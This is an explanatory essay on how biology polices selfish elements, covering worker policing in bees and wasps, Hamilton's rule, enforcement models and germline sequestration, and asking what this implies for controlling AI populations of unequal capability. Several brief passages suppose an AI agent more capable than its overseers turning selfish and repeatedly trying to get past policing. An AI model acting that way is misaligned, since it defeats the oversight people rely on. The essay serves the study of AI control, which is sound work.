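# What biological policing of selfish elements suggests about controlling unequal AI populations

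## What do policing and selfish parts mean in biology?

Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, a behaviour biologists call worker policing. A colony has one queen, which lays nearly all the eggs, and tens of thousands of workers, which are her daughters. Workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and because male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, a worker can produce a son on its own. A few workers try. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used enzyme markers to tell the workers' eggs from the queen's and estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though anything from 4% to 14% would fit the data. Other workers remove these eggs so fast that half disappear in roughly half an hour, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Ratnieks and Visscher had already shown by experiment in 1989 that workers discriminate strongly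 against worker-laid male eggs.

Genes, cells and animals often belong to larger units, such as genomes, bodies and colonies, that depend on their cooperation. Natural selection can favour a part that exploits its unit. Much of the research on cooperation tries to explain why these units still hold together most of the time, and policing is one explanation.

### Parts inside wholes

Life has nested layers. Genes sit in genomes, genomes in cells, cells in bodies and, among ants, termites and some bees and wasps, bodies in colonies. Each layer began when things that had copied themselves separately joined and lost their independence. Biologists call this step a major transition.

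Natural selection works on anything that makes copies of itself, passes on its traits and varies in how many copies it leaves. Genes, cells and whole animals all fit that description, so selection acts at several levels at once and can favor a trait at one level while opposing it at another. An animal normally carries two copies of each gene, and each copy gets into half of its eggs or sperm. Suppose a rare gene gets into 90% of them instead, but also reduces its carrier's number of offspring by a fifth. The carrier then transmits the gene at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary gene in a healthy animal. The gene therefore spreads even though the animals that carry it have fewer young.

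Those numbers are invented, but genes of this sort exist. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) describes a version of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* whose male carriers father only daughters. The geneticist Sergey Gershenson reported a similar chromosome in a related fly in 1928, and noted that the shortage of males could drive a population extinct. The approaching collapse of its host population does not stop such a gene from spreading.

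A selfish element is a gene, cell or individual that raises its own reproduction at the expense of the larger unit it belongs to. Egg-laying worker insects and cancer cells are both examples. "Selfish" describes this effect on reproduction and implies no motive. In 1945, the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren applied the idea to certain surplus chromosomes in plants, writing that they "need only be useful to themselves."

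*Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes such elements as widespread across the tree of life, although geneticists long treated them as curiosities. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026) reports them in the genomes of all eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to that review, they tend to spread in one of two ways. Transposable elements, which account for around half of human DNA, copy themselves and insert the copies elsewhere in the genome. Meiotic drive elements, like the gene in the example above, disable or outcompete the eggs or sperm that lack them.

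### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The best-known explanation for restraint is kinship. Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a gene. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection can favour a costly act of help when

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Take an animal that gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more. Full siblings in most animals have a relatedness of 0.5, so *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and the helping trait spreads. Between half-siblings, with a relatedness of 0.25, the same act yields 0.75 and the trait declines.

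Costs and benefits are very hard to measure in living animals, so Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used simulated robots. Groups of eight pushed food to a wall, and each robot's "genome" of 33 numbers determined how it moved and whether it kept the reward or shared it with the other seven. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and bred 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination. Sharing became common whenever *r* exceeded *c*/*b* and stayed rare whenever *r* was lower. A field study, *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that the rule also held in a small bird. Helpers' relatedness to the chicks they feed is only 0.16, and helping lowers their survival.

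Researchers have long disputed how far Hamilton's rule extends. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) reports a consensus that the classical form works when the fitness effects of social behaviour are linear and independent of one another, and derives a family of more general rules for cases where they are not. The robots' rewards added up, so their success supports the rule in the kind of case where it was already most widely accepted.

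A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which lowers the average relatedness among her workers to about 0.3. Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* that this is far too low to explain why fewer than one worker in a thousand tries to lay eggs. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40% of the workers lay eggs. The end of policing may not explain the whole increase, because the workers also lose the supply of queen's eggs they would otherwise rear. But the size of the increase suggests that much of the workers' restraint is a response to policing.

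### Policing and enforcement

Policing is action by group members that removes or reduces what another member gains from selfish behaviour. It need not act on the offender directly; a worker bee that eats an egg does nothing to the bee that laid it, and that bee may lay again. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reserve the word "punishment" for acts that deter an individual from future selfishness, such as an attack.

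Enforcement is the wider class of mechanisms that suppress selfishness, and it includes policing, punishment and built-in limits on reproduction. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, give it a formal definition. Let *zᵢ* be how selfishly partner *i* behaves, and *βᵢ* how much that partner's behaviour matters to the individual doing the enforcing. If this individual invests an amount *a* in enforcement, the selfishness it experiences is

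$$y(a) = \sum_i \beta_i(a)\, z_i(a)$$

and the investment counts as enforcement if raising *a* lowers *y*. The formula shows two ways of doing this. Imagine two partners with selfishness of 0.2 and 0.8 that matter equally, so that *y* is 0.5. An individual that shifts nine-tenths of its dealings to the better partner brings *y* down to 0.26 without changing anyone's behaviour, which is partner choice. If it instead forces the worse partner down to 0.2, *y* falls to 0.2, and that is partner manipulation.

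Using this definition, Ågren and colleagues found enforcement at every level of life. Many species use small RNA molecules to silence transposable elements. In most complex cells, the energy-producing mitochondria come from only one parent, which limits competition between rival strains. Damaged animal cells often kill themselves before they can become tumours. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by controlling how much each larva eats. A fig tree can abort fruits containing the young of wasps that failed to pollinate it.

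The argument depends on the range of these cases. Relatedness can explain cooperation among the cells of a body, which descend from one fertilised egg, but not alliances between different genes in a genome or between a fig and a wasp. According to an essay the authors published alongside the review under the same title, they started from the idea that shared fate explained such alliances, since all the genes in a body are "in the same boat". They gave up this idea largely because transposable elements share the fate of the body's other genes and multiply anyway. In their revised view, shared fate seldom prevents selfishness directly, but it gives the other parts something to lose, so selection can favour those that suppress the selfish one.

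They tested this logic with six mathematical models, ranging from molecules in a primitive cell to plants and their pollinators. They first ran each model without enforcement, and selfishness evolved and damaged the larger unit. When enforcement could also evolve, it did so in every model over a wide range of conditions, though it could be rare or ineffective if it greatly reduced fitness. In the primitive cell, the molecules' common interest was too weak to produce much self-restraint but strong enough to favour molecules that slowed one another's copying, which led to cooperation.

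Ågren and colleagues do not present enforcement as the only force at work, or always the main one. They also admit that their survey could include only systems in which someone had looked for enforcement. This could make enforcement seem either more or less common than it is. Researchers are more likely to publish their results when they find enforcement, but enforcement that works well leaves little selfishness to observe and often takes an experiment to reveal.

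The biologists Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted the review's central claim but objected to its definition of "enforcement". Ågren and colleagues describe two complaints in their published reply. The first was that "enforcement" ordinarily means manipulation by force that benefits the actor at the receiver's expense, and that the review used the word much more broadly. The second was that the review blurred an essential difference between securing cooperation by harming partners and securing it by helping them. Ågren and colleagues respond to the first complaint that a technical term needs a clear definition more than a familiar one, and that the everyday meaning would include predators and parasites. They respond to the second with the example of an animal and its gut microbes. The host can feed the useful strain or poison its rivals, and both can have exactly the same effect on the microbes'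 evolution.

The first answer is convincing. The second shows only that harm and help sometimes have the same effect, not that the difference seldom matters. A threat that deters everyone takes few resources to maintain, whereas a reward must be given each time a partner cooperates. The broad definition also makes it less surprising that enforcement appears at every level, since it includes partner choice, cell suicide and the shape of a flower. Comparisons between related species provide better support. In insect species whose workers remove one another's eggs more effectively, fewer workers have active ovaries. In fig species that abort unpollinated fruit more readily, more of the wasps carry pollen.

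Policing in the narrower sense may also be harder to evolve than the review's models imply. *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* (El Mouden, West and Gardner, 2010) re-examined an influential model by the biologist Steven Frank, in which policing evolves to suppress cheating completely when relatedness is low. Frank had implicitly assumed that policing reduces an individual's fitness less when selfishness is common. Without that assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. Large groups made policing even less likely, and it persisted more easily than it arose. In both sets of models, the outcome depends heavily on how much enforcement reduces the enforcer's fitness.

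### Unequal parts and unequal agents

That cost depends partly on which party has more power, which in this literature means the ability to get its own way in a conflict. Honeybee workers have power over larvae because they control the food, and over any single laying worker because they outnumber it. Power also depends on information, since a bee that cannot tell a worker's egg from the queen's cannot police it. A selfish gene or tumour cell's only advantage may be that it copies itself faster than its neighbours.

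Plain force is the most familiar source. García-Ruiz and Taborsky (2024), in *Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations*, studied it in an African cichlid fish whose dominant breeders tolerate smaller helpers in their territory. In an experiment, a mesh kept helpers away from the eggs for half an hour. The breeders attacked these helpers more, and the helpers afterwards compensated with extra egg care, but only when the breeders could physically reach them. Breeders treated related helpers more leniently.

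In the cichlids, the stronger party does the enforcing, and Ågren and colleagues note that enforcement takes less effort when strength is unequal. Their most striking example is the bobtail squid, which picks up light-producing bacteria from the sea in each generation instead of inheriting them. The squid and bacteria are unrelated, yet the squid suppresses nearly all selfish behaviour in the bacteria because it controls the organ they live in.

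Artificial intelligence raises the same issue, but it is less certain which party will be stronger. An AI agent is a program, built around a trained model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. An AI population consists of many such agents that share an environment and may communicate, compete, copy themselves or create successors. The population may or may not evolve as a population of bees does, but its members will certainly differ in ability. Developers train models on different data and with different amounts of computing power, and older models stay in use alongside newer ones. Even two agents that run the same model can differ in ability if one has better tools or more computing time per problem. The capability gap is the difference in ability between an agent and those meant to keep it in check, and a single new model can widen it abruptly.

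Which of the mechanisms that restrain selfish genes, cells and insects would still work in an unequal AI population, where the agent that needs restraining may be more capable than the agents or people restraining it? Part of the difficulty is the enforcers' incentives. Biological enforcement evolves where the enforcers or their relatives gain from it. Ågren and colleagues think it is unlikely to evolve where there is no common interest to protect, as between males competing for a mate. A worker bee that eats a rival's egg belongs to a lineage that benefited from this behavior. An AI agent ordered to watch another agent has no such history, so its designers would have to give it a reason to police as well as the ability.

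## Why do members of a group police one another?

A worker bee gains no offspring of her own by eating another worker's egg. If selection favours the habit, the benefit must come through her relatives, and biologists have proposed two ways this could happen. According to the relatedness hypothesis, workers police because the egg that replaces the destroyed one is more closely related to them. According to the efficiency hypothesis, they police because egg-laying workers make the colony less productive. Both effects can operate together, and researchers have often tried to distinguish them.

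### Sons, brothers and nephews

The relatedness hypothesis depends on how ants, bees and wasps determine sex, a system called haplodiploidy. Females have two parents and carry two copies of each gene, but males come from unfertilised eggs, so they have no father and carry only one copy. All of a male's sperm are therefore genetically identical.

A worker's relatedness to a male in her colony is the chance that he also carries a gene copy picked at random from her. Her own son receives half of her gene copies, so her relatedness to him is 0.5. The queen's son is her brother, and he cannot have a copy that came from her father. The chance that the copy came from the queen is one half, and the chance that the queen also gave it to him is one half, so her relatedness to him is 0.25.

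Another worker's son is her nephew, and here the queen's mating habits matter. Suppose the queen mated with *k* males, each of which fathered an equal share of her daughters. If the chosen copy came from the queen, the other worker has it with a chance of one half. If it came from the father, the other worker has it only if she has the same father, which has a chance of 1/*k*, but in that case she is certain to have it. She then passes on half of her copies to her son, so a worker's relatedness to her nephew is

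$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\right) = 0.125 + \frac{0.25}{k}$$

When the queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness to her nephews, the sons of other workers, is 0.375, which is higher than her relatedness of 0.25 to her brothers, the queen's sons. The two values are equal when the queen has mated twice. Honeybee queens mate about ten times, which lowers relatedness to nephews to 0.15, so a worker that replaces a nephew with a brother gains 0.1 in relatedness. Relatedness alone therefore favors policing when the number of matings, *k*, exceeds 2. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank 2003) derives the same threshold on a scale that doubles all these values.

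Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, trace the idea to a 1984 paper by Starr. To allow for males that father unequal shares of the daughters, Starr also replaced *k*, the queen's number of mates, with 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If three males father 80%, 10% and 10% of the daughters, the effective number of matings is only about 1.5, so workers should leave one another's eggs alone.

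The conflict does not end there, because a worker is more closely related to her own son than to any other male. She would do best by laying eggs herself and eating everyone else's. The queen is related to her sons by 0.5 and to her grandsons by 0.25, so she gains from eating workers' eggs however many times she has mated, and queens in many species with small colonies do eat them.

### Do the bees recognise the eggs?

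The honeybee was the obvious species for testing the prediction, and *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) found the expected policing. In egg-removal tests, researchers use forceps to move eggs laid by queens and by workers into test cells, mostly in unrelated colonies, and count how many survive. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, a later study of the losses policing causes the colony, reports that bees in such tests killed about 98% of the workers' eggs but also about 50% of the queens'.

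Policing would badly harm a colony if workers normally destroyed half of their own queen's eggs, so the later study left the eggs where the queen had laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers wrongly removed 9.6% of her eggs from the cells for males and 4.1% from the cells for workers. Within three days, the queen refilled 85% of the emptied male cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells, which left about 1.5% of each kind of cell without an egg. The high losses in the earlier tests were probably due more to the forceps and the unfamiliar colonies than to the bees' ordinary error rate.

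Because handling affects both kinds of egg, the useful measure is how they compare. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) define the effectiveness of policing as

$$P = 1 - \frac{w}{q}$$

where *w* is the percentage of workers' eggs that survive and *q* the percentage of queens' eggs. For honeybees, tests lasting one day give 98.5% and tests lasting three days 97.7%, so nearly all the discrimination happens in the first day. Once the eggs hatch, it stops altogether.

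Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject some researchers' suggestion that the bees were only clearing out eggs that would never have hatched. Honeybees do not selectively remove dead eggs laid by a queen, and colonies that have lost their queen typically raise a large batch of workers' sons, so workers' eggs are generally viable.

### Relatedness or efficiency?

The tests show that honeybees police, but not why. If relatedness is the reason, workers' sons should be common in species whose queens mate once and rare in species whose queens mate many times. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this prediction in 50 species: 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. They used only genetic data on who had produced the males, from colonies with a queen in species whose workers have ovaries. Hammond and Keller compared evolutionary branches instead of treating each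 species as an independent case, because related species tend to resemble one another.

Relatedness did not predict who produced the males, and the weak trend ran opposite to the prediction. Workers produced less than a tenth of the males in 72% of the species, including 30 of the 43 in which workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. Colony size made no significant difference either. This counts against the idea that queens generally suppress their workers by force, since a queen could hardly dominate thousands of them.

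Hammond and Keller favor the explanation that policing makes the colony more efficient. A worker that lays eggs spends less time foraging and rearing young, and more time fighting over rank. If many workers lay, the colony may also have more male larvae than it can feed. Every member is then worse off, so a worker can gain from suppressing the others even if she is more closely related to the eggs she destroys than to the queen's. They also cite evidence from within species that workers in three kinds of ant adjust the colony's sex ratio according to how closely related they are, but do not use this information in the conflict over who produces the males.

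A larger survey revived the relatedness hypothesis. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that, across 90 species, workers' sons make up an average of 0.14% of adult males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to one another's, and 14% where the reverse is true. Both surveys allowed for shared ancestry among the species. The hundredfold difference is hard to dismiss, but even 14% is low for species in which relatedness gives workers no reason to police one another. Relatedness seems to affect how much workers reproduce, while something else keeps their reproduction rare almost everywhere.

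As Olejarz and colleagues point out, surveys of adult males also can't show whether workers are destroying one another's eggs or not laying any, since nearly all the males could be the queen's sons in either case. Direct observation can show this but covers fewer species. By 2016, researchers had found worker policing in every species they had studied with multiply mated queens, and in about 20% of those with singly mated queens. Olejarz and colleagues complain that supporters of the relatedness hypothesis count the first group as confirmation and explain away the second as a matter of efficiency. The complaint is fair, but the hypothesis is still testable, because a multiply mated species without policing would be strong evidence against it.

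Comparisons within one species would be cleaner. In the saxon wasp, some queens mate once and others several times, and an early study found that workers policed more in colonies whose queen had mated several times. But that study covered only nine colonies, and a later one found no such pattern.

The Florida carpenter ant provides a better test, because its queens mate only once and relatedness among the workers therefore stays the same as a colony ages. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, gave workers' eggs to 15 colonies at different stages of growth and counted the survivors after 24 hours. In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, median survival was 90%. Once the colonies had grown beyond 1,000 workers, it was zero, although nearly all of their own queen's eggs survived.

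This result shows that relatedness can't be the whole explanation, but it is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the efficiency hypothesis. Losing a worker's labour harms a small colony most, so policing should be strictest there. Moore and Liebig suggest that the loss is so severe that workers in small colonies gain nothing by laying eggs, so there is nothing to police. They found no males and no workers with developed ovaries in these colonies. They also suggest that the workers may be unable to tell a queen's eggs from a worker's. Ants recognise a queen's eggs by waxy chemicals on the surface, and the relevant compounds made up 35% of the coating on eggs from queens of large colonies, 12% on eggs from new queens and 3% on workers' eggs. If workers in a new queen's colony destroyed every egg without a strong queen signal, they would destroy her eggs too.

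Olejarz and colleagues show mathematically how easily efficiency can override the rule about two matings. They consider a new gene for policing, one copy of which is enough to make a worker police. While the gene is rare, police appear in two kinds of colony. If the queen carries one copy, half of her daughters police, and if one of her *k* mates carries it, a fraction 1/*k* do. Let *pₓ* be the proportion of males that are the queen's sons when a fraction *x* of the workers police, and *Eₓ* the number of young the colony raises, relative to a colony without police. The gene spreads if

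$$\frac{p_{1/k}+p_{1/2}}{2}\,E_{1/k}\,E_{1/2} > 2 - E_{1/2} - (1-p_{1/k})\,E_{1/k}$$

When policing has no effect on the colony's output, every *E* equals 1 and the condition reduces to *p*₁/₂ > *p*₁/ₖ. The proportion of males that are the queen's sons rises with the proportion of workers that police, so the condition holds when 1/2 exceeds 1/*k*, which is the old rule that *k* must exceed 2. Small changes in output can override this rule. Suppose the queen's sons make up 96% of males when a third of the workers police, 97% when half do and 99% when all do. With three matings, the gene fails to spread if policing lowers output by as little as 0.2%. With a single mating, it spreads if output rises by 0.3% when half the workers police and by 0.6% when all do.

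Those percentages are invented, but policing probably changes output at least slightly. It takes time and destroys some good eggs, but it may also free food and labour. Olejarz and colleagues note that reliable measurements of the net effect are hard to find. Until researchers have them for many species, they can use the number of matings to tell whether relatedness favours policing, but not to predict whether policing will evolve.

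### Why close relatives may need no police

Efficiency can also favour policing in groups that have no queen and no unusual way of determining sex. The standard model comes from Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*. It describes a group whose members share a resource, and in which taking a larger share damages the resource for everyone. Let *z* be one member's selfishness and *z̄* the group's average. Without policing, the member's fitness is

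$$w = \frac{z}{\bar z}\,(1-\bar z)$$

A member's share grows as it becomes more selfish than its neighbours, but the group's success falls as average selfishness rises.

Suppose everyone in a group has selfishness *z*, and one member becomes slightly more selfish. Its larger share raises its fitness at a rate of 1/*z* − 1. But its relatives tend to be more selfish too, so the group's average selfishness rises by *r* times as much, and each unit of that rise lowers fitness by 1/*z*. Selection stops changing selfishness when the gains and losses balance, at 1/*z* − 1 = *r*/*z*, which gives *z* = 1 − *r*. Every member's fitness is then *r*.

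Relatedness here means how related an individual is to its whole group, including itself. In a group of four strangers it is 0.25, because each member makes up a quarter of the group. Selfishness among them settles at 0.75, and fitness at a quarter of its maximum. In a group of near-identical members with *r* = 0.95, selfishness is only 0.05 and fitness is 0.95.

Policing enters as a second trait, *a*, which suppresses competition in the whole group but reduces the fitness of the member that does it by a fraction *ca*. As Frank restates the model,

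$$w = (1-ca)\left[\bar a + (1-\bar a)\frac{z}{\bar z}\right]\left[1-(1-\bar a)\bar z\right]$$

The middle factor now divides a proportion *ā* of the resource equally and leaves the rest open to competition. Policing spreads from an initial level of zero if *c* < 1 − *r*. It should therefore evolve among the four strangers if *c* is below 0.75, but in the near-identical group only if *c* is below 0.05.

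The reason is that the groups gain different amounts from policing. Suppose that *c* is 0.1 and everyone polices fully. Competition then stops, and each member has a fitness of 0.9. That is much better than the strangers' 0.25 without policing, but worse than the near-identical group's 0.95. Close relatives have little reason to evolve policing because they already restrain themselves. If copies of one AI model counted as near-identical relatives, which is far from obvious, the same reasoning would apply to them. Such a group is peaceful but has no policing to stop a member that turns selfish for some reason outside the mathematical model.

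Policing seems to evolve easily among strangers partly because, in the model, it takes away a proportion of an individual's fitness. If selfishness in the group has already made that fitness low, an individual that polices loses little. El Mouden and colleagues removed this assumption when they re-examined the model.

It is also unclear why any member should police when it could leave the job to others. In the model, when one of four strangers starts policing, it raises the group's average by only a quarter of its own effort, and the other three benefit without any effort of their own. Frank examines a harder version in which policing brings no immediate gain. Cooperative members make a sacrifice to expel selfish ones, and the group does better only in a later period. This policing can also evolve, more readily when the later period matters more to total fitness. The members that made the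 sacrifice still belong to the improved group, so part of the benefit returns to them. Members that expect to leave soon would not have this reason to police.

*The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) puts Frank's fitness formula into an explicit genetic model and compares families of full siblings with families of half-siblings. With the level of competition held fixed, selection between families favoured costly policing more strongly among full siblings, just as it does other kinds of sacrifice. Individuals that police lose out to those around them that don't, so they do better when the beneficiaries carry the same genes. Low relatedness therefore does not itself help policing to evolve, although *c* < 1 − *r* is easily misread that way. But lower relatedness also allows more competition to evolve, which makes policing more valuable. When the two traits evolve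 together, this second effect can outweigh the first, and the less related groups end up with more policing.

Their model also suggests that real populations may not often reach the outcome Frank calculated. Many combinations of policing and competition gave the same fitness, and police could coexist indefinitely with "civilians" that did no policing. New mutations could move the population towards Frank's outcome, but the number of generations required was on the order of one divided by the square of the mutation rate. At one mutation per 100,000 copies, that would be about ten billion generations. A species' present level of policing may therefore depend as much on the order in which its mutations arose as on its relatedness.

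### When policing makes selfishness not worth trying

Policing can prevent selfish acts as well as undo them. If other workers will almost certainly eat a worker bee's eggs, she loses little by not laying any and can spend her time on work that helps her relatives. In *When Resistance Is Useless*, Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) use the term acquiescence for cases where individuals give up a selfish attempt because policing makes it unlikely to benefit them. The bee does not need to foresee this, because over many generations selection removes the tendency to lay eggs that seldom survive.

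Their model asks when a single worker would gain by laying in a colony where no other worker does. Let *n* be the number of workers, *q* the number of male eggs the queen lays for each one a laying worker could produce, and *S* the survival of workers' eggs relative to the queen's. The worker replaces a fraction *S*/*q* of the queen's sons with her own. If she stops working, the colony also raises 1/*n* fewer males and young queens. Laying pays if

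$$\frac{S}{q}\,(0.5-0.25) > \frac{1}{n}\,(0.25+r)$$

where *r* is her relatedness to her sisters. It stops paying when *S* falls below (1 + 4*r*)*q*/*n*. With values for the honeybee (35,000 workers, *q* = 25 and *r* = 0.3), the threshold is 0.0016, so policing must be about 99.8% effective to deter everyone. For the European hornet, with 400 workers, *q* = 2.5 and *r* = 0.67, 97.7% is enough. Large colonies are harder to deter, because each worker's labour is a smaller part of the whole and her absence costs her relatives less.

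The model predicts that, without any policing, about 56% of workers would lay eggs in the honeybee, 33% in the common wasp and 19% in the hornet. Wenseleers and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of workers have active ovaries, and conclude that this lower rate is probably a response to policing.

The honeybee figures fit the theory less well than this comparison implies. Policing in that species is about 98.5% effective, below the 99.8% threshold, and in the model the number of laying workers drops steeply only near that threshold. At 98.5% effectiveness, about 49% of workers would still lay eggs under the model, but fewer than 0.1% actually do. The measured effectiveness may be slightly too low, since an increase of little more than one percentage point would remove the discrepancy. Otherwise, something the model omits also keeps workers from laying.

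The broader prediction, that better policing goes with fewer attempts, does not depend on the exact threshold. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested it in the honeybee and nine wasps, the only species for which they had data on relatedness, policing and the number of workers with active ovaries. Six of the ten show the pattern:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
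|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

Across all ten species, a smaller percentage of workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). In colonies with a queen, more workers had active ovaries where they were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82), which is the opposite of what voluntary restraint would produce. Less related workers police one another more effectively, and this policing appears to have a stronger effect than kinship.

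When colonies lost their queen, they also lost the policing, and the pattern reversed. Closer relatives then showed more restraint, with a correlation of −0.79, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Policing had hidden this effect of kinship. Ten species are a small sample, and the table contains exceptions, such as the Norwegian wasp, in which losing the queen made no difference. The reversal is still strong evidence, because an explanation based on some other difference between the species would have to account for both patterns.

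Conflict over which larvae become queens offers a separate test. A female larva can generally pass on more of her genes as a queen than as a worker, but a colony needs very few queens. In most bees, including honeybees, food determines the outcome, and a larva in a small worker cell gets too little to become a full-sized queen. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker cells become miniature queens anyway. They make up 86% of the queens reared but only 22% of those that head colonies, mainly because workers kill most of them. Wenseleers and colleagues calculate that a miniature queen's survival is 4.6% of a normal queen's, and only 0.6% of the females in worker cells develop into miniature queens.

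In *Melipona*, another group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells with similar amounts of food. Adult workers therefore cannot control which larvae become queens, and between 5% and 14% of females do, far more than a colony can use. The workers kill the surplus queens, but this does not deter larvae from becoming queens, because all queens come from the same kind of cell and none is more likely to be spared because of where she was reared. Killing many offenders deters others only if an individual does better by holding back than by trying.

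Acquiescence also requires that an individual lose something by making the attempt. A worker that lays eggs loses time she could have spent raising relatives, whether or not the eggs survive. In Frank's model, when individuals lose nothing by being selfish, policing can make them invest more in competition, because they need greater effort to gain the same advantage. Among the four strangers, selfishness rises from 0.75 without policing to 1.2 when policing suppresses half the competition. The group can withstand this while policing continues, but a group with selfishness above 1 would collapse if policing stopped. An AI agent that loses almost nothing by repeating a failed attempt may be closer to this case than to the honeybee's, so catching nearly all of its attempts would not by itself give it a reason to stop.

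## How do bodies keep rogue cells out of the next generation?

In Frank's model, a group of near-identical relatives gains little from policing. An animal's cells normally all descend from one fertilised egg, but its body still has several ways of restraining them because they do not stay identical. Cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA before dividing. Most of these mutations do nothing or harm the cell, but occasionally one makes a cell divide faster or ignore signals to stop, and that cell's descendants then outnumber their neighbours.

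Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals* that relatedness matters at the gene controlling the behaviour, not across the whole genome. Two cells may share every other gene, but a new mutation in one of them makes their relatedness at that gene zero. The body's high overall relatedness therefore gives no protection against the mutant.

Starting each generation from one cell and setting the reproductive cells apart early help keep selfish mutations out of later generations. Limits on cell division, programmed cell death and the immune system restrain mutant cells during the animal's lifetime.

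### Starting again from one cell

A single-cell bottleneck, in which each offspring grows from one cell, turns differences between cells in one body into differences between bodies. Selection between bodies then works against selfish mutations. Suppose a tenth of an animal's cells carry such a mutation, and ignore sex for simplicity. If the animal reproduces by budding off a thousand cells at a time, nearly every bud starts with about a hundred mutants. These can exploit the other nine hundred cells as the bud grows, and their share can rise with each generation. If each offspring instead grows from a single cell, about a tenth of the offspring consist entirely of mutants and the rest have none. The all-mutant offspring have no cooperative cells to exploit, so they develop badly and leave few young.

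The slime mould *Dictyostelium* forms its fruiting body without a bottleneck. Separate amoebae gather together, and some form a sterile stalk while others become spores. Howe and colleagues report that the gathering cells have an average relatedness of 0.98 in nature, but that selfish lineages can still form more than their share of the spores. Complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grow by cell division rather than by gathering.

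However, many animals go without a bottleneck for long periods. For decades, laboratory strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* have reproduced only by splitting in two, and they seem to function as well as strains that reproduce sexually. An occasional bottleneck may be enough, or selfish mutations may take longer to build up than theory suggests. The bottleneck may also have evolved for another reason. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* presents a mathematical model in which releasing single cells is often the best way to reproduce simply because it leaves the parent group as large as possible.

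### Setting the germline apart

The germline is the set of cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and the soma is the rest of the body. Germline sequestration means setting the germline apart early in development, so that no other cells can contribute to offspring.

In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, molecules from the mother are spread unevenly through the egg, and the cells that inherit them become the germline. Two founding germ cells are distinct after four rounds of division. Sea urchins set their germline apart between the third and fourth divisions, mice about six and a half days after fertilisation and humans after several weeks. The germ cells then stay largely inactive while the other cells build the body, and produce eggs or sperm much later. To test how strict the separation is, researchers removed the founding cells from early roundworm and sea urchin embryos. The animals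 grew normally, but their reproductive organs contained no eggs or sperm because no other cells could replace the missing ones.

However much a mutant skin cell in such an animal multiplies, none of its descendants will become an egg or sperm. The animal's offspring inherit the germline's version of the gene, which lacks the mutation. A somatic cell can therefore pass on its genes only by helping the germ cells, which carry copies of nearly all of them.

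Sequestration does not protect against mutations that arise before the germline separates or within the germline. Some mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide faster, so they take up a growing share of a man's sperm as he ages. Howe and colleagues describe the resulting "paternal age effect" disorders, whose frequency rises with the father's age faster than the mutation rate alone would predict. Such a mutation benefits a stem cell in the father but disrupts the child's development. Because the child grew from one cell, all of its cells carry the mutation, so selection can act against the mutation.

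### Did sequestration evolve to prevent conflict?

The biologist Leo Buss argued in the 1980s that early sequestration results from competition between cell lineages. In an early animal where many cells could still become eggs or sperm, a mutation in one cell might make its descendants commit to the germline sooner. Those descendants would supply the eggs and sperm before other lineages could, so the offspring would inherit the mutation. Repeated over many generations, this would move sequestration towards the start of development, provided that it did not harm the body too much.

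Howe and colleagues doubt that separate reproductive cells first evolved to control conflict between cells, because the first animals probably had so few cells that selfish mutations would seldom have arisen before an animal reproduced. They suggest that the separation first evolved because specialisation made the body more productive, and that selection against conflict may later have moved it to an earlier stage of development.

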